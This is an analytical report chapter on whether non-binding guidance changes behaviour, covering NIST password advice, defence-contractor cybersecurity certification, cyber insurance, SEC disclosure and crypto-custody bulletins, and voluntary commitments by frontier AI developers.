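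Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, tested 120 of the most popular English-language websites against advice from NIST and academic research. Only 13 percent followed all of it. They tried 40 of the most common passwords on each site; 71 sites accepted all 40, and another 19 blocked fewer than half. Fifty-four sites still required particular types of character, five years after NIST had advised against it. The sites were run by some of the largest companies on the internet, so a lack of money or expertise probably doesn't explain these results.

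In a later study of far more sites, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, Alroomi and Li (2023) wrote software that tried to open accounts with chosen passwords, and inferred each site's policy from the ones the site accepted. They obtained results for more than 20,000 of the million most popular websites. Three-quarters allowed passwords shorter than eight characters, and 12 percent accepted single-character passwords.

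They also compared the policies with successive versions of NIST's guidelines. About 42 percent of sites satisfied the lowest level of the 2004 version, and 31 percent satisfied the 2017 version. The 2017 figure overstates compliance because it covers only the provisions that NIST worded with "should". Only 1.8 percent of sites met the provisions worded with "shall", which include the eight-character minimum and the check for common passwords. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, the share was 3.9 percent.

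A site can also match NIST's advice by accident. More than 80 percent of the sites did not require any particular type of character, as NIST now recommends, but many of them had hardly any rules. The most common minimum length was five characters. Alroomi and Li examined 500 sites with that minimum and found that 85 percent ran on Shopify, an online shop platform that set it by default. They estimated that if Shopify raised its default to eight, up to a third of all the sites in the study could meet the modern minimum. As with YouTube's automatic sponsorship labels, one company's default may have more effect than advice to thousands of shop owners.

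Apthorpe and colleagues reviewed the policies on the websites of 135 well-regarded colleges and universities in the United States and Canada, last checking them in May 2025. The table shows how many institutions had each practice.

| Practice | Required for everyone | Required for some | Recommended | NIST's advice since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone | 70% | 11% | 4% | Use it |
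| Regular password changes | 27% | 10% | 13% | Stop |
| Particular types of character | 46% | 10% | 13% | Stop |
| Security questions | 26% | 4% | 11% | Stop |

The universities were much better at adding the new safeguard, a second proof of identity, than at dropping old ones such as required password changes, although the new one costs more and annoys users. NIST's advice was equally public in all four cases, so something else must explain the difference. Insurers often ask about a second proof of identity, and universities have seen many attacks on accounts that lacked one. Nobody presses a university to stop requiring password changes, and an IT manager who drops the requirement may fear being blamed if someone later breaks into an account.

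Some organisations keep old rules on purpose. One university acknowledged on its website that regular password changes were no longer best practice but introduced them anyway, at a longer interval. A German study that Apthorpe and colleagues cite found similar behaviour at companies after the national cybersecurity agency dropped its advice on password expiry. Some staff still believed that regular changes improved security, and other rules required them in some industries, such as finance.

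None of these studies measured the same organisations before and after 2017, so they can't show how much the new guidelines changed what organisations did. The university study also measured published policies, not what the login systems enforced. Apthorpe and colleagues emailed 100 IT departments to check their findings and got four useful replies. But the results suggest that organisations can keep following NIST's advice after NIST stops recommending it. They built the 2004 rules into their software and habits, and the 2017 version set no deadline for removing them.

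The new version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, turns the advice against required character types into a "shall not" and sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only protection. Private websites remain free to ignore it, and some may be getting the opposite advice. TechRadar reported on a study by NordPass, which sells a password manager, that marked websites down for allowing passwords without special characters, which a website must do to follow NIST.

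### Whether an attack prompts adoption

If advice alone has little effect, a costly attack might persuade a company to take it. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same product database in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They studied 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment) in 2019 or 2020. They matched each to an organisation in the same narrow industry, with a similar number of employees, that had not reported an attack, and compared the security products of both groups in 2018 and 2022.

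| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST functions covered (out of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product types covered (out of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The attacked organisations and the others were nearly identical before the attacks. Both groups then covered more of the framework, but the attacked organisations added about half a function more. They also gained coverage of core products such as firewalls, while the others did not. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the total number of products was not. The evidence is therefore stronger that victims filled gaps than that they bought more of everything.

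The attack is a plausible cause, but the study has only one year of pre-attack data, so nobody can check whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate. The database's product classifications also changed between 2018 and 2022. This should affect both groups alike, but it makes growth within each group hard to interpret.

The results don't show that victims turned to NIST. Hajizada and colleagues sorted the products into NIST's functions themselves, so a company that bought a backup system after losing its data would count as covering "recover" even if nobody there had heard of the framework. Its insurer, customers or security consultant may have insisted on the purchase. Even after an attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions.

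### The AI framework

Much less is known about how the AI Risk Management Framework affects companies. Companies say they use it. Microsoft promised in July 2023 to implement it, and many vendors publish tables that match their own policies to its headings. But no public study seems to measure what companies do differently as a result.

Such a study would be hard to do. A researcher can test a password policy from outside in a few minutes, but the AI framework mostly concerns internal work, such as deciding who is responsible for a model and recording its risks before release. The framework also has no pass mark, so a company can truthfully say it "aligns" with it after matching existing policies to the headings without changing any of them.

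Legal and political support for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has also been unstable. Colorado has dropped the legal defence it gave companies that follow the framework, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. A company deciding whether to build a programme around the framework could reasonably wait for the next version.

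### SP 800-171 in defence contracts

SP 800-171 also began as non-binding guidance, but the Defense Department added a clause to its contracts that required contractors handling sensitive information to implement it by the end of 2017. By June 2020, according to GAO, about 95 percent of the department's contracts contained the clause, excluding purchases of ordinary commercial products.

For several years the department mostly trusted contractors to comply. In July 2019 its inspector general reported that it did not consistently track whether they had implemented the requirements. The auditors also found basic failures at contractors they examined, including weak passwords and a lack of multifactor authentication. The clause had made the advice formally binding, but the chance of detection (p in the earlier formula) was close to zero.

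From November 2020, contractors had to assess themselves and report a score. A company that meets all 110 requirements gets 110 points, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is –203. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87 percent had a score below 70. The survey was done for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and had an interest in finding a problem, but contractors had little reason to report lower scores than they deserved. The survey is therefore fair evidence that, nearly five years after the deadline, many had not done what their contracts required.

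### False-claims settlements

A contractor that misreports its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. This raises the chance of detection even without inspections, because the people most likely to know that a score is wrong work for the company.

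In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024, and Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million in 2025.

The clearest case of a wrong score is MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it the true score was –142. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025.

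Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 later that year. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, instead of scoring the systems that held defence information. The case illustrates another weakness of self-assessment, because the contractor chooses which systems to assess as well as what score to give them.

Few of the tens of thousands of contractors have reached such settlements, so the settlements are weak evidence of how common false scores are. They also don't reveal whether other contractors became more honest. A contractor that reads about MORSECORP might fix its systems, lower its reported score, or stop paying consultants to find out its true score.

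### Certification by outside assessors

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announced in 2019. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) describes three levels. Level 1 covers basic protections. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and either the company itself or an outside assessor checks compliance, depending on how sensitive the contract is. Level 3 adds more controls, and government staff do the assessment.

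Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and made self-assessments at the first two levels a condition of winning new contracts. Phase II would have required outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026. The department had estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, but fewer than a thousand had a certificate when Phase I began.

The Department of War suspended Phase II of CMMC on 13 July 2026, before it started, but kept the self-assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, and that officials were worried it would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Contractors must still protect the information and comply with SP 800-171, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out.

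A task force was to recommend reforms within 60 days. By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totaling over 10,000 pages (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). More than half supported the pause, but this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think, since companies that expect high costs have the most reason to respond. Universities also asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

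Self-assessment scores have reached a record high, but Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors doubt their own scores. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two August surveys with similar findings, by CyberSheath and the software company Kiteworks. Some of the increase is probably real, because contractors had spent years preparing for outside assessors. But the scores rose just as they became a condition of winning contracts, when companies have the most to gain from exaggerating. Nobody can say how much of the increase is real without outside assessments.

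The suspension could help researchers find out what certification adds. They could scan companies' systems for known flaws over the next few years and compare companies that had already passed an outside assessment with similar companies that cancelled a planned one. Some companies will go ahead with their assessments anyway. IS Partners, which sells compliance services, notes that large contractors may still require a Level 2 certificate from their suppliers, so the pressure on those suppliers now comes from a private customer.

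### The software attestation

Federal buyers tried a lighter approach with software. After Russian hackers got into several agencies through an update to a SolarWinds product, the president ordered NIST and other agencies in 2021 to improve the security of the software the government buys. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following practices from the Secure Software Development Framework.

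The government published the form in March 2024. A senior executive at each company had to sign it and confirm, among other things, that the company developed its software in a secure environment and checked it for known flaws. Producers of critical software had until June 2024 to submit it, and others had until September. A company that could not confirm a practice could submit a plan for fixing the gap.

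The attestation was weaker than the SP 800-171 regime because the signer confirmed a few broad practices instead of scoring 110 specific ones, and because there was no general programme of audits. In January 2025 President Biden ordered companies to start submitting evidence that the government could check. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement for attestations, calling it burdensome. Each agency now decides what to ask for and may still use the form.

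The general requirement therefore lasted less than two years from the first deadline. No published study seems to have examined whether software became safer in that time. The end of the requirement would have given large vendors little reason to change how they develop software, whether they had already changed their process or had only signed the form.

Withdrawing the attestation form does not remove the financial risk of making false claims about software security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming to meet standards that included NIST's. The case did not depend on the form, and the government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

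### Federal purchases of AI

Federal buyers have not turned NIST's AI framework into a scored list of requirements, as the Pentagon did with SP 800-171, but have written other terms into AI contracts instead. In April 2025 the budget office told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In July an executive order limited agencies to buying language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under guidance issued that December, agencies were to put these principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a summary of how the model works and an acceptable use policy. A vendor that already publishes such documents can comply without changing its model.

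The government's spending on these products was small at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google charged 47 cents. The companies presumably wanted federal users, experience and reputation more than the revenue. That gives the government some influence, but a company selling at a loss also gives up little revenue if it withdraws.

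A dispute in early 2026 tested how far that influence went. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

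Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion when the dispute broke out, so the full value of the contract was less than 2 percent of a year's sales. The threat of losing it did not change the company's position. With the supply-chain label, the government was no longer acting only as a customer. The label was potentially much more costly than losing the contract, because it could discourage other defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work.

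The dispute also shows that a buyer's terms do not always make a product safer. The Pentagon used its contract to seek fewer restrictions on how a model could be used, whereas with SP 800-171 it had sought more protection for its data.

### The limits of purchasing power

A contract gives a company a reason to follow NIST's advice only if the company wants to sell to the government. Most of the websites that Alroomi and Li tested sell nothing to the government, so no purchasing rule would apply to them. Even a contractor may change only part of its business. SP 800-171 applies to the systems that handle the government's information, so a manufacturer can move that information to a few well-protected computers and leave the rest of its network unchanged.

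Small suppliers may leave the defence market rather than comply. The Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, or $35,000 a year, before the cost of the security measures themselves. A hypothetical machine shop that sells $500,000 of parts a year to defence customers at a profit of 5 percent earns $25,000 from this work, so it would lose money by staying. The same bill would matter little to a company with defence sales of $50 million.

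A programme can look more effective than it is when non-compliant contractors give up defence work. If 40 of 100 contractors comply and 30 of the others leave, the share that complies rises from 40 to 57 percent, although no company has improved its security. The government's information may be safer because fewer non-compliant companies hold it, but the military also has fewer suppliers.

The companies that remain may find it cheaper to sign a false statement than to meet the requirements. An outside assessor makes lying harder but also adds most of the cost that drives small suppliers away. According to SC Media, the Pentagon has chosen for now to keep those suppliers and rely on self-assessments and evaluations by its own staff.

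## Insurers, investors and auditors

A company that sells nothing to the government may still need insurance, investors and, if its shares trade publicly, an auditor. A common claim is that these private parties enforce what agencies only recommend. The evidence is strongest in accounting, where one staff bulletin changed which services some banks offered. It is weaker for insurers, because researchers know what insurers ask applicants but little about whether asking improves security. It is weakest for investors, because most studies measure what companies disclose rather than what they do.

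### What insurers ask

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of an attack, such as restoring data, notifying customers and, under some policies, paying a ransom. It can enforce guidance only if insurers ask about the recommended practices and charge more or refuse cover when the answers are poor. Companies then have to respond by improving their security instead of going without insurance, and the improvements have to reduce losses. Companies without a policy are outside this process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) notes that most Fortune 500 companies have cyber insurance, but many smaller businesses and local governments do not.

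The best evidence on the security questions insurers ask comes from Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* They collected 68 application forms that insurers and brokers in the UK, the United States and Australia had published online, nearly all dated between 2016 and 2023. The forms averaged 26 security questions, but some had fewer than five and one had 168. Adriko and Nurse matched each question to three standards: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO 27001, and Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls that the UK government promotes.

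The forms matched Cyber Essentials best. Each of its five controls appeared in at least 60 percent of the forms, and firewalls appeared in 84 percent. The match with ISO 27001 was uneven. Four-fifths of forms covered encryption, but 60 percent had no question about managing security incidents and 97 percent had none about how the applicant buys or develops software. The table shows the results for NIST's framework.

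| NIST function | Forms with at least one matching question |
|---|---|
| Identify | 79% |
| Protect | 97% |
| Detect | 90% |
| Respond | 19% |
| Recover | 4% |

These figures are generous, because a form needed only one question to count. Only one form asked about every category within any of the five functions. The figure for "recover", though, makes insurers look more careless than they are. Many forms asked about backups, which a company needs to recover from ransomware, but NIST's framework lists backups under "protect". Some insurers also provide their own incident response teams, so they may see less need to ask whether the applicant has one.

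Insurers do not seem to have taken their questions from NIST. American forms matched its framework slightly less well than the whole collection did, and 8 percent of them had no questions about "protect", compared with 3 percent overall. Adriko and Nurse describe an earlier study of 24 forms, which found that insurers concentrated on controls, such as malware protection and backups, against the losses they would have to pay for. Insurers with that motive would probably ask about backups even if NIST had published nothing.

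### Whether insurers check the answers

An insurer can follow up an applicant's form with a phone call, a network scan or an audit. But according to Adriko and Nurse, many insurers rely mainly on the form, especially for small businesses whose premiums would not cover the cost of an inspection. Most questions ask whether a control exists, not whether it works. Some are badly worded. A company that installs updates every two weeks might truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it does so monthly.

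Insurers can check a customer's security after a claim instead of before selling the policy. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which a company can exaggerate its security to get a lower premium, and the insurer can pay for an audit after an attack and refuse the claim if the company lied. Auditing every claim would waste money on honest customers, but companies could lie without risk if the insurer never audited, so the insurer does best by auditing selectively, often enough to deter exaggeration.

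Insurers sometimes act when a customer has given a false answer about its security. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multifactor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation, which left it without cover for the attack.

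Such disputes explain only a minority of the shortfalls in payment. In a survey reported in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Provides Both Carrot and Stick for Cyber Security*, 14 percent of the companies whose claims were not fully paid blamed a lack of required defences, while 63 percent said their costs had exceeded the policy's limit. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, also finds that cyber insurers generally pay claims. This suggests that an applicant that overstates its security runs only a modest risk of losing its cover.

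### Whether better security earns a lower price

A healthcare survey suggests that insurers reward companies for using NIST's framework. The HIPAA Journal's *Higher NIST CSF and HCIP Coverage Linked with Lower Cyber Insurance Premium* reports that premiums rose by 6 percent a year at organisations whose main security framework was NIST's, and by 18 percent at the others. The survey covered 54 healthcare providers and insurers, and four of their vendors, at the end of 2023. Its sponsors were the research firm KLAS, the American Hospital Association, two healthcare security groups and Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals.

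With only 58 organisations, a few unusual renewals could produce much of the difference. The comparison also does not show that the framework caused the difference. Organisations that use the framework may have been larger, made fewer claims or had more money for security to begin with, and any of these could have kept their premiums down. The survey measured adoption by what organisations said about their own security.

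Even if the whole difference were a reward for using the framework, it might be too small to change a decision. Suppose two hospitals each pay $200,000 a year for cyber insurance. If their premiums rise by 6 and 18 percent, one will pay $212,000 and the other $236,000. The $24,000 saving would not pay for one full-time security specialist, although it would grow if the gap continued for several years. A refusal to insure the hospital at all would be a stronger incentive, particularly if its lenders or customers require a policy.

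The survey also suggests that insurers were not directing these organisations' security work. On average, the organisations had put more of the "respond" function in place than any other, and less of "identify". Insurers seldom ask about "respond" on their forms but usually ask about "identify". However, the forms came from many industries, and federal health privacy rules already require hospitals to have procedures for security incidents.

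### Whether insured companies become more secure

Companies say that insurance makes them improve their security. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 97 percent of organisations with a policy said they had invested in their defences to help with their insurance. Most said this had helped them get cover or a better price. Sophos sells such defences, and the answers do not show how large the investments were or whether the organisations would have made them anyway.

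Researchers disagree about how much cyber insurers improve their customers' security. Adriko and Nurse cite interview research in Sweden which found that insurers do require customers to adopt controls, and British research that reached a similar but less firm conclusion. They also cite an argument that competition leads insurers to lower their prices and demand less of customers. The law professor Shauhin Talesh, whose book on cyber insurers draws on interviews, observation and industry documents, concludes that insurers' risk management services make customers look responsible but do little to improve data security. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly finds that most insurance policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

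The disagreement may partly reflect changes in the market. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers raised prices, reduced cover and became stricter about controls such as multifactor authentication. An insurer has more power to make demands when its competitors are turning customers away. If so, insurers' influence will weaken whenever cover becomes cheap again, even if the recommended practices stay the same. A company that cannot meet strict conditions may also give up on insurance without improving its security.

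Some evidence links the controls insurers ask about to fewer attacks. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers on its security questionnaire with their later claims. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident as those that did not. Multifactor authentication made a much smaller difference. But organisations that automate their settings probably do other things well too, and the comparison does not show that an insurer persuaded them to start.

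The missing evidence is a comparison over time. An insurer could add a requirement for offline backups to a randomly chosen half of its renewals, then track how many customers in each half set up offline backups, left for another insurer or made a claim. Insurers hold the data for such a test, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

### Insurance for AI

Insurers have less experience with AI, and some have responded by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American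 had asked state regulators to let them add AI exclusions to their policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use them.

A blanket insurance exclusion does nothing to enforce guidance. Suppose two companies use chatbots to advise customers, and only one tests its chatbot as NIST recommends. If both have the same exclusion, both lose cover for bad advice, despite the testing. The exclusion may still make each company more cautious, since it would have to pay for any harm itself, but it could drop the chatbot or buy separate cover instead of following a framework.

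Specialist policies come closer to what supporters of private enforcement have in mind. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The insurer first assesses how well the tool works, and the policy can pay if the tool's performance later falls well below that level. That same year another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that draws partly on NIST's AI framework. Companies undergo an outside audit and technical tests against the standard, and can then buy insurance.

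This arrangement would fix a weakness of cyber insurance, because the insurer would rely on tests and not just on the applicant's word. But a company that sells both a standard and insurance tied to it has a reason to pass applicants, at least until it has to pay their claims. These products are also too new for their claims records to show whether certified AI systems cause fewer losses. An insurer that cannot estimate those losses has little basis for setting a discount for each safeguard.

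### What companies tell investors about cyber risk

Investors could also put pressure on companies if they can tell which ones have poor security. In October 2011 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, published guidance on disclosing cyber risk. The law already required companies to disclose significant risks, and the staff explained that these could include cyberattacks. They asked companies to describe their own circumstances and avoid generic statements. In February 2018 the SEC's commissioners issued their own guidance, which added advice on the board's role and on insider trading before a company announces a breach.

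Companies disclosed more after the SEC issued its guidance in 2011, but a mention of cyber risk became less informative. In *SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Guidance and Disclosed Cybersecurity Risk Factors* (2018), Li, No and Wang tested whether companies that disclosed cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later. They were before the guidance, but afterwards the mere presence of a disclosure no longer predicted incidents, so the rise in disclosures doesn't by itself show that the guidance worked. A likely explanation is that companies with little to report had added a paragraph to be safe.

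The wording of the disclosures still contained useful information. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2023) compared each company's disclosures with those of companies that had been hacked. Companies whose language was more similar were more likely to suffer an attack later. Shares in the riskiest companies by this measure also earned up to 8.3 percentage points a year more than others on average, but did badly when worries about cyberattacks increased. This suggests that investors pay less for the shares of companies they consider exposed. Managers who want a higher share price therefore have a reason to improve security, but they could also make their disclosures sound less alarming.

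Yahoo's case shows that guidance might achieve little even at a large company. Its security staff learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts. For nearly two years afterwards, although the 2011 guidance was in place, the company's reports to investors described a breach only as something that might happen. Yahoo disclosed the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, and its successor paid the SEC $35 million in 2018.

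When the SEC proposed binding rules in 2022, it said that disclosure had improved since the two guidance documents but remained inconsistent. The guidance may have contributed to this improvement, but neither the SEC's assessment nor the studies of disclosure measured whether companies became harder to hack. The final rules of 2023 require companies to report a significant incident within four business days of deciding that it is significant, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

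### Private equity owners

An owner who controls a company can demand changes directly, without relying on the share price. The former CFPB official told Parrillo that some private equity investors demand changes based on guidance. Private equity firms usually plan to sell a company within several years. A buyer's lawyers will look for practices that could lead to a lawsuit or enforcement, and the buyer may offer less if they find any. The firm therefore has a reason to deal with legal risks that a manager might hope to ignore.

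The opposite effect is also plausible, because an owner who plans to sell soon may avoid spending on risks that will appear only after the sale. The evidence here is one experienced person's account of companies she dealt with. It does not show how many private equity firms behave this way, or whether they care about guidance from agencies that rarely sue.

### An accounting bulletin on crypto-assets

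A public company must have an outside auditor check its annual accounts. SEC staff publish their views on difficult accounting questions in staff accounting bulletins. The Congressional Record's *GAO Legal Decision Regarding SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin 121* (2023) explains that the staff started the series in 1975 partly to help small accounting firms, which had fewer chances than large ones to learn the staff's views in meetings.

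SEC staff accounting bulletins have little formal force. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*, published on 31 March 2022, repeats the standard notice that such statements "are not rules or interpretations of the Commission". But SEC staff review companies' accounts and can ask for corrections or refer a company to the enforcement division. An auditor who approves a method that the staff have publicly rejected risks a later correction to the client's accounts. Because a company needs its auditor's approval every year, the pressure to follow the bulletins is more like a pre-approval requirement than the distant threat of a lawsuit.

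Bulletin 121 concerned companies that hold crypto-assets such as bitcoin for customers, a service called custody. Custodians of shares and bonds normally leave customers' assets off their own balance sheets. The SEC's staff thought crypto-assets carried unusual technological and legal risks, so they expected a custodian to record a liability equal to the assets' market value, along with a matching asset. They also asked for details in the notes to the accounts, such as who held the cryptographic keys. They expected most public companies to start with their accounts for the first period ending after 15 June 2022.

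The two entries cancel out, so the custodian's net worth does not change. But banks must fund a share of their total assets with their own capital, such as money from shareholders. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of bitcoin for customers and must have capital equal to 5 percent of its assets. Under the bulletin it needs another $500 million. If it charges customers 0.1 percent a year, it earns $10 million, or 2 percent of that capital, before costs. If the price of bitcoin doubles, the bank needs $1 billion. A custodian that is not a bank could make the same entries without meeting a bank's capital requirements.

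This difference allows a rough comparison between banks and nonbanks. SIFMA (2024), a securities industry association, and three other trade groups complained to the SEC that the bulletin had kept banks from offering custody on a large scale, while nonbanks continued to offer it. In January 2024 the SEC approved 11 funds that hold bitcoin. Banks usually act as custodians for such funds, but none did for these, and one nonbank held the assets of most of them. The trade groups said they objected only to the balance-sheet entries, not to the disclosures. They were lobbying for a change, but their complaint is consistent with the difference in costs.

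The clearest individual case is U.S. Bank, which started bitcoin custody for investment managers in 2021 with a partner, NYDIG. An executive told Bloomberg Law that the bank paused the service after the SEC's guidance because of the capital the service would need (*U.S. Bancorp Resumes Crypto Custody as Regulators Clear Path*, 2025).

BNY is a more awkward case because it launched its digital custody service in 2022, the year of the bulletin. The trade groups had said only that banks could not offer custody "at scale", so a small service would not contradict them. The bulletin also became more flexible. The ABA Banking Journal's *SEC official outlines possible exception for crypto accounting restrictions on banks* (2024) reports that the SEC's chief accountant gave a speech describing an arrangement, raised by a bank, that would fall outside the bulletin. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Update on Crypto-Asset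 Safeguarding & Custody* (2024) says that the exception let a major bank offer custody of bitcoin and ether without the balance-sheet entries. By describing the exception in public, the chief accountant let other banks design similar arrangements, much as Parrillo recommends.

### After the bulletin's withdrawal

The GAO concluded in October 2023 that the SEC bulletin was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as it had for the leveraged lending guidance and the CFPB's car-loan bulletin. The SEC had argued that its bulletin showed at most what its staff would recommend. The GAO replied that it could reasonably expect companies to change their behaviour, because the staff who wrote the bulletin also monitor companies' accounts. Congress then voted to overturn the bulletin, but President Biden vetoed the resolution, according to Orrick's *SEC rescinds SAB No. 121 regarding its cryptoasset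 interpretive guidance* (2025).

The SEC's staff withdrew the guidance on 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. Under *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 122* (2025), a custodian applies the ordinary accounting rules for possible losses, which in the US require it to record a liability only if a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. The bank in the example would usually record nothing for bitcoin it was holding safely, so it would no longer need the extra $500 million.

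U.S. Bank resumed its service on 3 September 2025 and extended it to bitcoin funds. Laura Cote, an executive at the bank, told Banking Dive that the withdrawal had let the bank move faster, as had an OCC notice that March confirming that banks could take part in certain crypto activities. She also mentioned demand from fund managers, who were keeping their bitcoin with companies such as Coinbase. In August 2026, Global Custodian's *Citi unveils Custody+ offering; expects Bitcoin custody roll-out this year* reported that Citi, another large bank, expected to introduce bitcoin custody before the end of the year. BNY extended its service to the European Union in October, according to Asset Servicing Times' *BNY expands its Digital Asset Custody platform in the EU*, although it was European law that made this possible.

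A service that stopped after guidance appeared and returned after it was withdrawn is better evidence of the guidance's effect than insurers or investors have produced. But other causes probably contributed. Bitcoin lost more than half its value in 2022 and several crypto companies collapsed, which would have made any bank hesitate. By 2025 prices had recovered, the new funds had created demand, and bank regulators had become friendlier to crypto. The evidence also comes from a few banks and their trade groups, rather than from figures for how much bitcoin each custodian held before and after.

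The case also cannot show how much of the pressure came from auditors, because a bank that ignored the bulletin would have had to persuade its auditor, answer the SEC's staff and explain its accounts to bank examiners at the same time. Most of the cost to banks came from binding capital rules that the SEC did not write. For a custodian outside those rules, the bulletin mainly meant two more lines on the balance sheet and longer notes.

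## Non-binding oversight of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Agencies write guidance documents for banks and device makers but have written few for these companies. Governments have mostly asked them for voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

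In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They would have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release (red-teaming) and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

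In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items based on the wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers separately searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what the item described. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

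The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The table shows some of the best and worst items.

| Item | Companies with public evidence (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
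| Cover every named risk in red-teaming | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Among the eight promises, labelling scored highest, at 92 percent. But half the companies got their points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Protection of model weights scored lowest. Wang and colleagues report its average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five earned all three points, so the average can't exceed 21 percent.

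These scores measure what companies publicly say they do. A company may guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it for security reasons, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Wang and colleagues also have no scores from before July 2023, so they can't show that the commitments changed anything.

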